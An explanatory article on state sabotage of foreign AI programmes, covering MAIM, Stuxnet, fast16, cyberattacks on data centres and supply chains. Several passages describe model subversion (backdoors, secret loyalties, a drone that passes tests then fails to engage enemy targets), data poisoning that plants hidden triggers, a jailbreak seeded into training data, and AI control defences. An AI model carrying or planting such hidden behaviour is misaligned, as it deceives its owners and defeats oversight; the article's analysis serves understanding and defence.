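# State sabotage of foreign AI programmes and the domestic political limits on it

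## What counts as sabotaging an AI programme

Sabotaging a foreign AI programme means deliberately damaging or degrading another country's effort to develop and run artificial intelligence systems. Governments have covertly sabotaged rivals' weapons programmes for at least two decades. Since 2025, strategists have publicly discussed whether states will, or should, do the same to AI programmes. In March of that year, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described the best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, states deter one another from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

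How much sabotage of an AI programme matters depends on which parts of the programme it can damage and how much time the victim would lose. It also depends on who inside the sabotaging country can prevent the operation, delay it or change its form. Who can do so is harder to establish than it would be for an ordinary policy, because a government can hide sabotage from its own legislature and voters as well as from the victim.

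### Sabotage, espionage, export controls and open attack

Espionage takes something from a programme and leaves it running. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused four Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "distilling" American models, which means questioning a model at length and training another on its answers. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, as AP reported in *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. If the agencies are right, the American companies have lost part of their lead but still have every model they had before.

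A government that uses export controls to bar the sale of advanced chips to a rival may slow the rival's programme considerably, but it publishes the rule and damages nothing the rival already owns.

A missile that destroys a data centre harms an AI programme as surely as malicious code does. Hendrycks and colleagues put both on one scale, which climbs from espionage through covert sabotage and visible cyberattacks to physical strikes. A state that attacks openly accepts being identified as the attacker, at home as well as abroad. Most of the political difficulty in this subject comes from hidden attacks.

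Espionage and sabotage overlap in practice. In July 2025 a source in Ukrainian military intelligence claimed that hackers had taken technical documents from Gaskar Group, a large supplier of drones to the Russian army, and had destroyed all the data on its servers. If the claim is true, the break-in was both espionage and sabotage. But Denisova reports in *Ukrainian cyberattack 'paralyzes' major Russian drone supplier, source claims* that the Kyiv Independent could not verify the account and that the company's website was still working. Stealing model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model) is also hard to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues list it at the same level as covert attacks on training, but the owner still has a working copy, so the theft is espionage if sabotage means damage.

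*AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden tampering with models, distinguishes "model sabotage" from "model subversion". Model sabotage leaves a model less capable, less efficient or less reliable. Model subversion plants behaviour in the model, such as an ideological slant, a backdoor (a hidden trigger for misbehaviour) or, hardest to build, a secret loyalty to someone other than its owner. One of the paper's examples of subversion is a military drone that passes every test and then fails to engage targets carrying the enemy's markers. Both kinds of attack degrade the rival's programme, so both are sabotage in the broad sense. A state that only wants to gain time can just make the rival's model worse, whereas planted behaviour is useful only if the rival trusts the model enough to use it.

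### Covert, clandestine and overt operations

Officials use "covert" and "clandestine" for different kinds of secrecy. A covert operation conceals the sponsor, while a clandestine one conceals the operation itself, according to the Pentagon definitions that DeVine (2022) collected for members of the US Congress in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. In one covert operation DeVine describes, President Eisenhower authorised the CIA in 1953 to orchestrate the overthrow of Iran's elected government. Iranians could see their government fall, but the American role was secret.

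A clandestine example is fast16, malware from about 2005 that falsified the results of engineering simulations. It was meant to go unnoticed by the people running the simulations, and security researchers worked out what it did only in 2026. An operation can be both covert and clandestine, and fast16 appears to have been both.

The clearest recent case of an overt operation is Ukraine's strike on a data centre of Yandex, the Russian technology company, in October 2026. UNN's *They struck our data centers, so we responded* (2026) reports that President Zelensky publicly said Ukraine had carried out the strike in response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres, but withheld the details. Russia had been at least as open about its own attacks, judging by Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox’* (2026).

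A sponsor that conceals its role keeps deniability, meaning it can disown the operation. The victim must establish who carried out the attack and convince others, a problem called attribution. A sponsor can keep its deniability in public long after other governments know it was responsible. In the United States, "covert action" is also a legal term, and whether an operation meets the definition determines who must approve it and which congressional committees are told about it.

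### What an AI programme depends on

Developers make a model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's weights using data. They then need more computation to run the finished model. The processing capacity for both is called compute. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the rest of the programme exists to make good use of those chips.

| Part | What it contributes | What its loss would do |
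|---|---|---|
| Chips | The calculations for training and for running models | Training slows or stops, and a country that cannot make its own chips has to wait for a foreign supplier |
| Power and cooling | Electricity for the chips, and a way to carry off their heat | The whole site stops, even if every chip is intact |
| Data | The material a model learns from | The model learns less; if someone has tampered with the data, it may learn the wrong thing |
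| Software | Coordination of many thousands of chips, and recovery when some fail | Runs crash or waste compute, or errors enter the results unseen |
| Model weights | The finished product of training | Deletion costs the developer a training run unless it kept copies; alteration can leave a model that works, but badly |
| Skilled people | Design, operation and the diagnosis of faults | Work slows, and every other kind of damage takes longer to find and repair |

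The physical parts of an AI programme are the easiest to find. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory, models two countries that each build up their own compute, power, water, data and workforce while trying to degrade the other's. It estimates that one Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws some 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Nobody can hide a site that large. It is also hard to replace at short notice, because racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling and older data centres would have to be rebuilt to take them. The model is qualitative, so it is much more useful for seeing where an adversary could apply pressure than for judging how far each kind of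 pressure would set a programme back. The paper leaves compromised chip supplies and data poisoning (planting material in training data so that the AI system trained on it misbehaves) to later work.

Damage to data, software or weights is harder to detect than a loss of power. A disappointing model has many possible causes, and its developers may spend weeks looking for a mistake of their own. A saboteur who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to prefer these targets, even where cutting the power would do more harm. The staff who can repair a training run are also best placed to ruin one. *AI Integrity* points to junior researchers and engineers, who handle training pipelines and weights directly and attract less attention than executives.

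### Why a state might want to slow a rival

A government might sabotage a rival's AI programme because it fears the rival will succeed. If advanced AI brought a decisive military advantage, for instance by finding an opponent's nuclear submarines or stopping its missiles, a state without it would be at the mercy of one that had it. The government might also fear that the rival will build a system too capable for its makers to control, with consequences for everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that both fears give states a reason for sabotage, since a powerful AI threatens them whether or not its owner controls it. A state afraid of being overtaken can steal the rival's work as well as damage it, but a state afraid of a runaway system gains little from a second copy. Fear does not always lead a government to act. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered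 crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it never did so. *AI Sovereignty* adds the more ordinary motive of holding back a competitor's industries, including those where AI now drives research.

### The public record as of December 2026

No government is known to have publicly confirmed covertly sabotaging a foreign AI programme. There have been many reports of espionage, several open attacks on data centres, accusations of preparing for sabotage, and a growing number of proposals.

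Espionage, proven or suspected, is the most familiar form of sabotage against an AI programme. In October 2026 the FBI charged an OpenAI employee with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, then called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" of the AI race, but he did not say that a state was behind this case (Asianet Newsable, *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*).

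All the open attacks took place during wars. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relays Iranian media reports that a US-Israeli strike in April hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports Iran's national AI platform. Ukraine's campaign against Russian data centres followed in the autumn. The damage is more certain than whether AI was the target. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes one strike as an attack on Russia's AI ambitions, and ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that the strikes derailed AI research. According to Politico, as summarised in UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt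 services in Russia*, the purpose was to disrupt military planning and communications. Data centres also support payments, food delivery and taxi apps, so an attack on one can set back an AI programme unintentionally.

One of the allegations comes close to sabotage of an AI programme. In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, published a study of data-centre security based partly on talks with national security officials and data-centre operators. The firm had learned of an attack on a component at an American AI data centre that would have shut the site for months if it had worked. TIME's *Exclusive Report* on the study names neither the component nor the attacker, so outsiders cannot check the story or tell whether a state was involved.

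Washington and Beijing also accuse each other of pre-positioning, which means gaining hidden access to a system now in order to disrupt it later. In August 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman repeated the charge that the NSA had done this at China's National Time Service Center and said Washington had never responded to it, according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. He was responding to US law enforcement, which had just disrupted internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using, as CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) reports. Neither accusation singled out an AI programme. In June 2026 Senator Tom Cotton raised the possibility of a less direct method when he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether China was feeding American opposition to new data centres. His claim is still an allegation, and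 Broadband Breakfast's *Sen. Cotton Alleges Chinese Influence Behind U.S. Data Center Backlash* (2026) notes that he also acknowledged Americans' "valid concerns" about energy costs.

Among the proposals and scenarios, MAIM is the most developed. Barnett and Scher (2025) examine a similar "Threat of Sabotage" world in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and call thinking about it "nascent". They wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Other American writing is written from the defender's perspective. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* treats theft and sabotage as separate Chinese threats to models that US companies have not yet released, but it is mostly about theft.

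The lack of any confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, and the fast16 malware is the best reason for caution. Its name surfaced in 2017, in a leak of hacking tools allegedly from a group with suspected ties to the NSA. The security company SentinelOne did not publish an analysis until April 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Identify Fast16 Sabotage Malware That Pre-Dates Stuxnet*, the malware introduced small, systematic errors that could slow a research programme. A month later, researchers at Symantec and Carbon Black identified the target as simulations used in designing nuclear weapons. *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (The Hacker News, 2026) explains that the program acted only when the simulated material reached a density that uranium attains inside an imploding bomb, and that it spread across the local network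 so that a second computer would give the same wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the victims at one point went back to an older version of their software to escape the errors, and that the attackers then adapted the malware to that version too. About twenty years passed between the attack and its explanation, and the American link is still only a suspicion.

A training run offers similar cover because, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, its outcome is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong. The lack of a confirmed case may therefore be only weak evidence that no sabotage has happened. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that covert sabotage of an AI programme has or has not happened, and that nine in ten such operations would still be unconfirmed today. The lack of a confirmed case should then lower their estimate from 50 per cent to about 47. The nine in ten is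 invented, and the true figure is unknown and probably varies with the kind of attack. Customers and suppliers would notice if a data centre shut down for months, so the lack of a confirmed case is somewhat better evidence against that kind of attack than against slight damage to a model.

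## Cyber operations against training runs and data centres

A state that hacks an AI developer to slow it down can either stop its computers or corrupt the models they produce. No confirmed case of either is public, so most of what researchers know about how such operations might work comes from attacks on other targets, chiefly Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and Ukraine's electricity grid.

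### The stages of an operation

A cyber sabotage operation usually has five stages: the attacker gathers intelligence about the target, gains access to its computers, stays hidden inside them, produces the damaging effect and is discovered. An unlucky attacker is discovered much earlier. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer 2021) examines five operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017 that researchers attribute to Russian-sponsored hackers. Most of them went wrong at one of these stages.

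A cyberattack can fail because the attacker misunderstands the target. Days before Ukraine's 2014 presidential election, hackers disabled the central election commission's computers, but they had overlooked its backups, and the commission was working again before voting day. In 2016 hackers tried to damage equipment at a substation near Kyiv, but a mistake over network addresses made some of their commands useless. Attackers can buy substation equipment and practise on it, but the in-house software that manages a large training run is harder to obtain, and the developer may rewrite it between models.

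Attackers often gain access because someone else is careless. The break-in that led to a power cut in western Ukraine in December 2015 began when someone opened an attachment emailed to staff at energy companies. The emails came from a Portuguese university's address and offered only general information about Ukrainian railways.

Hidden presence was by far the longest stage in that case. The hackers needed about five months to reach the systems that control the grid and another fourteen to learn how to operate them. All the affected companies noticed the intrusion months before the attack but none acted on it, so Maschmeyer attributes the hackers' success more to luck than to stealth. A leading AI company that expects foreign spies is probably more likely to act on signs of an intrusion.

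An attack can have its intended effect and still achieve little. The 2015 attack cut electricity to some 230,000 people, but engineers switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. AI developers can recover in a roughly similar way. *AI Integrity* notes that they routinely save snapshots of a model during training, and they can restart from the latest one. In a crash, they therefore lose the work done since that snapshot and the time it takes to repair whatever failed.

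An operation usually ends once the victim discovers it, because the victim can delete the malicious code and close the gap that let it in. The harm may continue, since the developer still has to decide which of its earlier models and datasets it trusts, and checking them could take longer than removing the intruders did. Even an operation that fails to achieve its aim might therefore delay the victim, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

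### Quiet degradation and visible disruption

An attacker who wants to stay hidden can try to make a rival's model slightly worse, so that the developer spends its full budget on a disappointing result. The closest known precedent is the fast16 malware, which falsified engineering simulations.

*AI Integrity* expresses little concern about this kind of attack, on the grounds that developers monitor performance and run standard tests, which make lost capability relatively easy to detect. If someone tampers directly with a model's weights, its error rate jumps, and anyone who compares it with saved snapshots will see the change. This argument is convincing for a finished model that suddenly gets worse, but less so for a new model still in training, because no healthy copy exists to compare it with. Developers can use smaller runs to predict roughly how a large one should go, so they would probably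 notice a shortfall big enough to matter to a rival government. It would be harder to find the cause and establish that someone was responsible.

The attacker also cannot easily tell from outside whether a rival's model is weak because of its sabotage or because of an ordinary failure, so it does not know whether to continue, stop or try something stronger. It would want to know how much time it had gained, but if the degradation is quiet, it may never find out clearly.

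Everyone can see when an attack has cut off a data centre's power or cooling. The victim starts repairs at once, investigators look for the culprit, and the government that ordered the attack has to be ready for retaliation. How long the site stays down depends mostly on whether the attack breaks anything. Engineers can reverse a tripped switch in hours, as they did in Ukraine. Destroying a component with a long waiting list for replacements might keep the site closed for months, as Gladstone AI said of the attempted attack it had heard about.

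### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Natanz in the late 2000s, is the best-documented example of cyber sabotage against a state's strategic programme. The United States feared that Iran's uranium enrichment would lead to nuclear weapons, and Israel was pressing to bomb the plant. President George W. Bush reportedly told his staff he needed a third option besides supporting an Israeli strike and relying on negotiations. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) retells this history and attributes the malware mainly to the United States and Israel. The inside account of the operation comes largely from journalists who interviewed American officials.

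Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, and a plant like Natanz needs thousands of them. Stuxnet reached their industrial control system and changed their speed, and over time the metal shook until it split. The control room displayed readings recorded weeks earlier, so the plant appeared to the operators to be running normally. According to Aanonsen, the managers were convinced that human error was to blame.

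Aanonsen describes years of planning and elaborate simulations for Stuxnet, and Maschmeyer, citing forensic evidence, puts its development time at five years. Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and an antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010.

The usual estimate is that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Aanonsen gives a figure of "over a thousand", citing work that includes a 2010 study by Albright and colleagues. How long those losses delayed Iran is much more contested. US officials claimed a setback of eighteen months to two years, according to Inquiries Journal's *Stuxnet: The World's First Cyber... Boomerang?*. The US helped to build Stuxnet, so its officials had an interest in a high number.

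Lindsay (2013) concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* that Stuxnet at best produced "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato adds that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold, from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 kilograms in 2013.

The most sceptical analysis, Barzashka's *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), describes the evidence of Stuxnet's impact as "circumstantial and inconclusive". Barzashka used data from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored the plant, and found that the 2009 version of the malware was neither very effective nor well timed, and that Iran may even have benefited overall. One reason, according to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that the attack exposed weaknesses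 in Iran's security that might otherwise have stayed hidden. The number of centrifuges rose after Stuxnet was discovered.

These estimates partly measure different things. The officials were talking about how long Iran would need to build a bomb, Lindsay about the rate of enrichment, and Barzashka about what inspectors could observe. A growing stockpile does not show that Stuxnet failed, since the stockpile might have grown faster without it, and nobody can observe whether it would have. But the plant produced several times more enriched uranium after the attack than before, so it had clearly not suffered a lasting setback. It seems reasonable to put the delay somewhere between too small to detect and two years.

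Barzashka's point about timing probably matters most for AI. Firstpost quotes her argument that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had already begun to make weapons-grade material, which it had not in 2009 and 2010. A saboteur therefore does best by striking when the rival is close to success. Inspectors could measure the amount and enrichment of Iran's uranium, but there is no agreed measure of how close an AI developer is to a decisive system, so a government could easily use its one good opportunity on a model that turns out not to matter.

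Natanz was also an easier target than a training run in some respects. The plant ran large numbers of similar machines in the same way for years, which gave the attackers time to rehearse and the damage time to accumulate, whereas a training run is over in months. Lindsay concluded from the effort involved that complexity makes cyber offence harder, and defence easier, than people generally suppose, so the advantage goes mainly to states that are already strong. According to the Hertie School, he now sees Stuxnet as "one thread" in campaigns that went on for two decades. If he is right, the delay caused by any single attack may be the wrong measure of what sabotage achieves.

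### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer's general explanation for results like these is the "subversive trilemma". Hackers cannot force a computer to do anything, so they have to secretly exploit flaws in a system that someone else designed and turn it against its owner. This makes it hard to combine speed (how quickly an operation produces its effect), intensity (how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches) and control (how far the attacker commands the target system and what happens through it). Improving one tends to make the other two worse, and no more than two can be at their maximum together.

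An attacker who hurries has less time to study the target and is more likely to make mistakes. Reaching more systems, or more sensitive ones, gives more people a chance to notice the operation. Keeping the damage contained takes extra preparation and usually means causing less damage.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Computers disabled shortly before a presidential vote | Service back within about 20 hours |
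| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people without electricity | Power back within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Substation near Kyiv shut down | Power back within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Mass destruction of data | Measurable harm to Ukraine's economy, with collateral damage |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption | Spread kept under control, negligible strategic gain |

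Five operations in a single conflict, four of them by the same hacking group, are weak evidence for a general law. The 2016 attack took the longest to prepare but did less in practice than the 2015 attack. It fits the theory only if potential effects count. Maschmeyer rates it as more intense because its malware could in principle have caused lasting physical damage.

Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts the trade-offs but thinks Maschmeyer overstates them. He argues that bomber commanders in the Second World War faced much the same ones, yet bombing was still an important part of the war. He adds secrecy as a fourth property that attackers trade off against the others. He also points to attacks that reach many victims through one shared weakness, such as the Russian intrusion through SolarWinds software, which exposed 18,000 organisations.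 And he suspects that states have held back from riskier operations because the stakes were too low. This is relevant to AI sabotage because a government that believed a rival was about to build a decisive AI system would regard the stakes as very high. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, argues that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent.

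If a training run lasts six months, attackers who start work on the day they hear about it have less time than the 2015 grid attack took, let alone Stuxnet. They could perhaps cause a crude, visible disruption that the developer can recover from. Careful degradation would require them to be inside the company long before the run begins, and to keep their access while the developer replaces its chips, software and staff. They would therefore have to break in before they know exactly which run they will want to spoil.

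The longer a careful operation takes, the more chances even a modestly vigilant developer has to find the intruders. If the developer had a 5 per cent chance each month of finding and expelling them, they would have about a 38 per cent chance of lasting nineteen months, the preparation time for the 2015 attack, and about a 20 per cent chance of lasting thirty-one. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and real companies will differ.

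An attacker would also find it hard to degrade a training run by the right amount, because the system's results surprise even the people who built it. The damage has to be enough to delay the programme without prompting an investigation. The effects of an attack on power or cooling are easier to judge but harder to confine to the AI work at the site.

### Data poisoning

Data poisoning seems to avoid the problem of access, because developers train their models partly on text from the public web, where an attacker can plant material. *AI Integrity* gives a case from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. He was working alone. The text let users get past the model's safety restrictions, as he intended, and the model otherwise went on working.

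Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the common assumption that poisoning becomes harder as models grow because each planted document makes up a smaller share of the data. The researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and repeated each configuration three times. They trained the larger models on proportionally more text, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

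The planted behaviour was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

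In another experiment, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German at a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the total. The team got similar results when they poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests.

Souly and colleagues showed that 250 web pages can plant a trigger in a model, not that they can ruin a rival's best model. They counted an attack as successful only if the model stayed normal without the trigger, and in the later-stage experiments the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. Planting a trigger plausibly takes far fewer documents than lowering a model's general ability, because an unusual phrase hardly occurs elsewhere in the data and little contradicts what the poison teaches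 about it. Every ordinary document helps to build general ability, so an attacker trying to lower it across the board would presumably have to compete with a much larger part of the data.

The experiment differs from a real attack in other ways. Frontier models have far more than 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviours were about as simple as possible. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching trigger. The team did not test whether their triggers would survive all the later training that a commercial model goes through, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

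Poisoning training data through the public web looks like a poor way for a government to delay a foreign AI programme. *AI Integrity* compares it to "spray and pray", since the attacker cannot control whether the developer's filters let the material through or whether the model learns what the attacker intended. The same text may also end up in the training data of companies in the attacker's own country. Poisoning is better suited to planting hidden behaviour in a model, and an insider who can see the filters and the private training data is much more likely to succeed at that.

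### Defences

*AI Integrity* sets out four layers of defence and considers all of them underdeveloped.

Developers can first secure the infrastructure by restricting who may change data or models, keeping logs that nobody can quietly alter, and requiring several people to approve each change. For a finished model, they can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later that it still matches. This does not work during training because the weights change at every step. Developers could instead make training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of the computation and compare the results. They could also record everything that goes into each step, but this would require an enormous amount of storage.

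Developers can also audit the data by recording where it came from and filtering out whatever looks suspicious, but the amounts involved make this difficult. *AI Integrity* considers a hypothetical model with five trillion parameters and 100 trillion tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one). Even if a filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, an attacker could get enough through by poisoning only about 0.0003 per cent of the data. This calculation assumes that 250 poisoned documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, so it is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate. Filters also discard good data, which makes the model worse. Some poisoned data is so well disguised that, in one experiment, a filtering model given an exact description of the attack still failed to remove it.

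Developers can also audit the model itself by testing its behaviour and examining its internals. *AI Integrity* recommends auditing every saved snapshot. Ordinary behavioural tests are unlikely to find a backdoor but are well suited to detecting lost ability, so audits should be more effective against a saboteur who wants a weaker model than against one who wants a treacherous model.

The last layer, known as AI control, is designed for a model that may already be compromised. Its users limit what the model may do, keep it in isolated environments and monitor its output. These measures can contain a planted behaviour, but they do not help a developer if sabotage has only made the model worse than it should have been.

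None of the four directly addresses the attack most like fast16, which is to secretly insert errors or inefficiencies into the training software. *AI Integrity* calls such attacks "quite plausible", especially in an intense arms race between the United States and China, but does not cover them. It also doubts that states would bother to sabotage models at today's level of capability, but expects this to change as AI becomes central to weapons.

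Security measures also slow the defender down. Extra approvals take time, and dividing knowledge among separate teams makes each team less productive. A developer that guards against sabotage therefore suffers some of the delay that a saboteur would hope to cause, even if nobody ever attacks.

### Alleged intrusions into Chinese computing and AI

Two recent allegations of theft concern the kind of target a saboteur of Chinese AI might choose. Independent investigators have not settled either one.

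In February 2026 an account calling itself FlamingChina posted samples of data that it said came from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, which serves more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies. The samples included military and aerospace material. The seller claimed to have over 10 petabytes of data, and a person who claimed to be the hacker told a researcher that copying it had taken about six months. Yee's *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers* reports that several experts who looked at the samples thought they were genuine, though CNN could not verify the origin of the data or the hacker's story. Nothing in the article suggests that the intruder damaged or altered anything.

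If the story is true, an intruder spent half a year inside the systems of a major Chinese computing centre and removed an enormous amount of data without setting off an alarm. That would mean an intruder could stay hidden there for a long time, which is the stage of careful sabotage most likely to be detected. It would not show that the same intruder could have corrupted the centre's calculations, because that requires a much better understanding of the work than copying files does.

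The other allegation comes from the Chinese side. Feng, writing in the Global Times, quotes an unnamed cybersecurity expert who traces a hacking group called NightEagle to the United States. The expert says the group's attacks, monitored since 2023, target Chinese companies in semiconductors, quantum technology, AI and large language models. In one case the group reportedly stole emails from key accounts for nearly a year. It then allegedly turned to organisations that use large models as that industry grew. The expert says its main purpose is to steal intelligence. A state-run newspaper and an anonymous source are weak grounds for blaming a particular government, and the article offers no technical evidence that outsiders could check. The claim is plausible in that American intelligence agencies have obvious reasons to follow Chinese AI closely. But stealing email for a year is at most reconnaissance,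 which usually doesn't lead to sabotage.

### AI systems as attackers and defenders

AI systems have become useful for hacking, which may change how much effort cyber sabotage takes. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the most advanced models could reshape cyber attack and defence within months. In September Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find weaknesses and write malware. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that discoveries of software flaws have reached record levels since the Five Eyes warning, but that attacks have not risen in proportion.

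Expertise has become easier to obtain. Martin also describes an Anthropic report on a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to search for flaws automatically and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates. A few years ago, people would have associated that kind of result with well-funded professionals.

Finding a flaw is only part of an operation, however. In the 2015 grid attack, the hackers spent five months getting to the control systems and another fourteen learning how to use them, so the attack would have taken more than a year even if AI had eliminated the first stage. AI will probably speed up the learning too, particularly where the attacker has already stolen the target's documents. It is less clear that AI helps an intruder stay unnoticed for months or predict what a small change will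 do to someone else's training run.

Defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, and to detect intruders. Maschmeyer expected AI to improve detection enough to offset what it gives attackers. Healey was more pessimistic, because new technology has often favoured the attacker and only the best-resourced organisations, the "security one percent", could afford defences built on AI. Leading AI developers probably belong to that group, and they can use their newest models before outsiders get them. Most of the electricity companies and maintenance contractors that their data centres depend on do not, so an attacker with cheaper tools has good reason to target them first.

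## Interference with chips, parts and software in the supply chain

No country makes everything an AI data centre needs. American sites depend on electrical equipment from China, and Chinese developers want American chips. A government can therefore damage a rival's programme through what the rival buys, without first breaking into its network. It can tamper with goods in transit, supply goods designed to fail, or withhold spare parts when the rival most needs them. None of these methods has been confirmed in use against an AI programme, so the precedents involve Soviet industry, internet equipment and pagers.

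### Tampering before delivery

To tamper with goods, a saboteur needs time alone with them, for instance in a warehouse or at a shipping company, and has to know which box is going to which customer. It does not need the manufacturer's help, and the manufacturer may never find out.

The best-documented case became public in May 2014, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. Agency staff had intercepted servers and routers on their way to foreign customers, installed surveillance devices, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed technicians opening a package from Cisco, an American maker of network equipment. The evidence is strong because it comes from the agency's own files. It shows that the NSA had the access a saboteur would need, since someone who can hide a surveillance device in a router could probably also add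 a fault. But the purpose was espionage, and the case is not evidence that the agency sabotaged anything.

Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama that such practices would destroy confidence in American technology. The company later began sending some equipment for sensitive customers to unrelated addresses to hide the real buyer from interceptors. A manufacturer in this position can truthfully say that it was a victim too, but its foreign customers cannot easily check this.

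A buyer can compare a delivered machine with one it knows to be clean, X-ray it, and check that its firmware (the basic software built into a device) carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Doing this thoroughly for a whole data centre would be slow. If ten servers in a delivery of 10,000 are compromised and the buyer inspects 500 at random, the chance of inspecting at least one of the ten is about 40 per cent, and the inspector still has to recognise the problem. But ten broken servers would hardly matter to a large training run, whose software already has to cope with failing chips. A saboteur would gain more from servers that keep running but return wrong results, though these are much harder to engineer.

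Software is easier to reach than hardware because suppliers keep sending updates after delivery. Russian hackers put malicious code into SolarWinds updates, which the company then signed and distributed. A signature shows who sent an update, but it doesn't protect against code that was altered before signing. An ordinary update also goes to every customer, including those in the saboteur's own country, so the saboteur has to confine the damage to the rival.

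### Goods designed to fail

A saboteur who wants to supply faulty goods has to control a manufacturer or set up a front company that the buyer trusts. This takes longer than intercepting a parcel, but it makes inspection less useful. If every unit has the same hidden defect, the buyer has no clean unit for comparison and may blame any failures on poor workmanship.

The United States reportedly sabotaged technology bound for the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. In 1981 France told the Americans about documents from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence had code-named Farewell. The documents described what Western technology the Soviet Union was secretly trying to acquire, and who was acquiring it. Gus Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council, wrote in an article published by the CIA in 1996 that the agency, helped by American industry, arranged for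 products to be altered and let Soviet buyers obtain them. The results he listed included bad computer chips in military equipment, flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and defective plans that disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

Weiss had proposed the scheme himself, so he had reason to present it as a success. His account in the CIA's own journal is still reasonable evidence that the operation existed, but much weaker evidence of how much damage it did.

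The most famous part of the story is more doubtful. Thomas Reed, another former National Security Council official, wrote in a 2004 memoir that doctored control software had caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. The Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a legal essay on sabotaging China's AI data, treats the explosion as fact. But Weiss's article does not mention one. A former KGB officer from the region said that bad construction caused the only explosion he knew of that year, and that workers repaired the damage within a day. Thomas Rid, a scholar of cyber conflict, found no press reports from the time to support Reed, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents. The explosion should not count as an example of what supply-chain sabotage can achieve unless better evidence appears.

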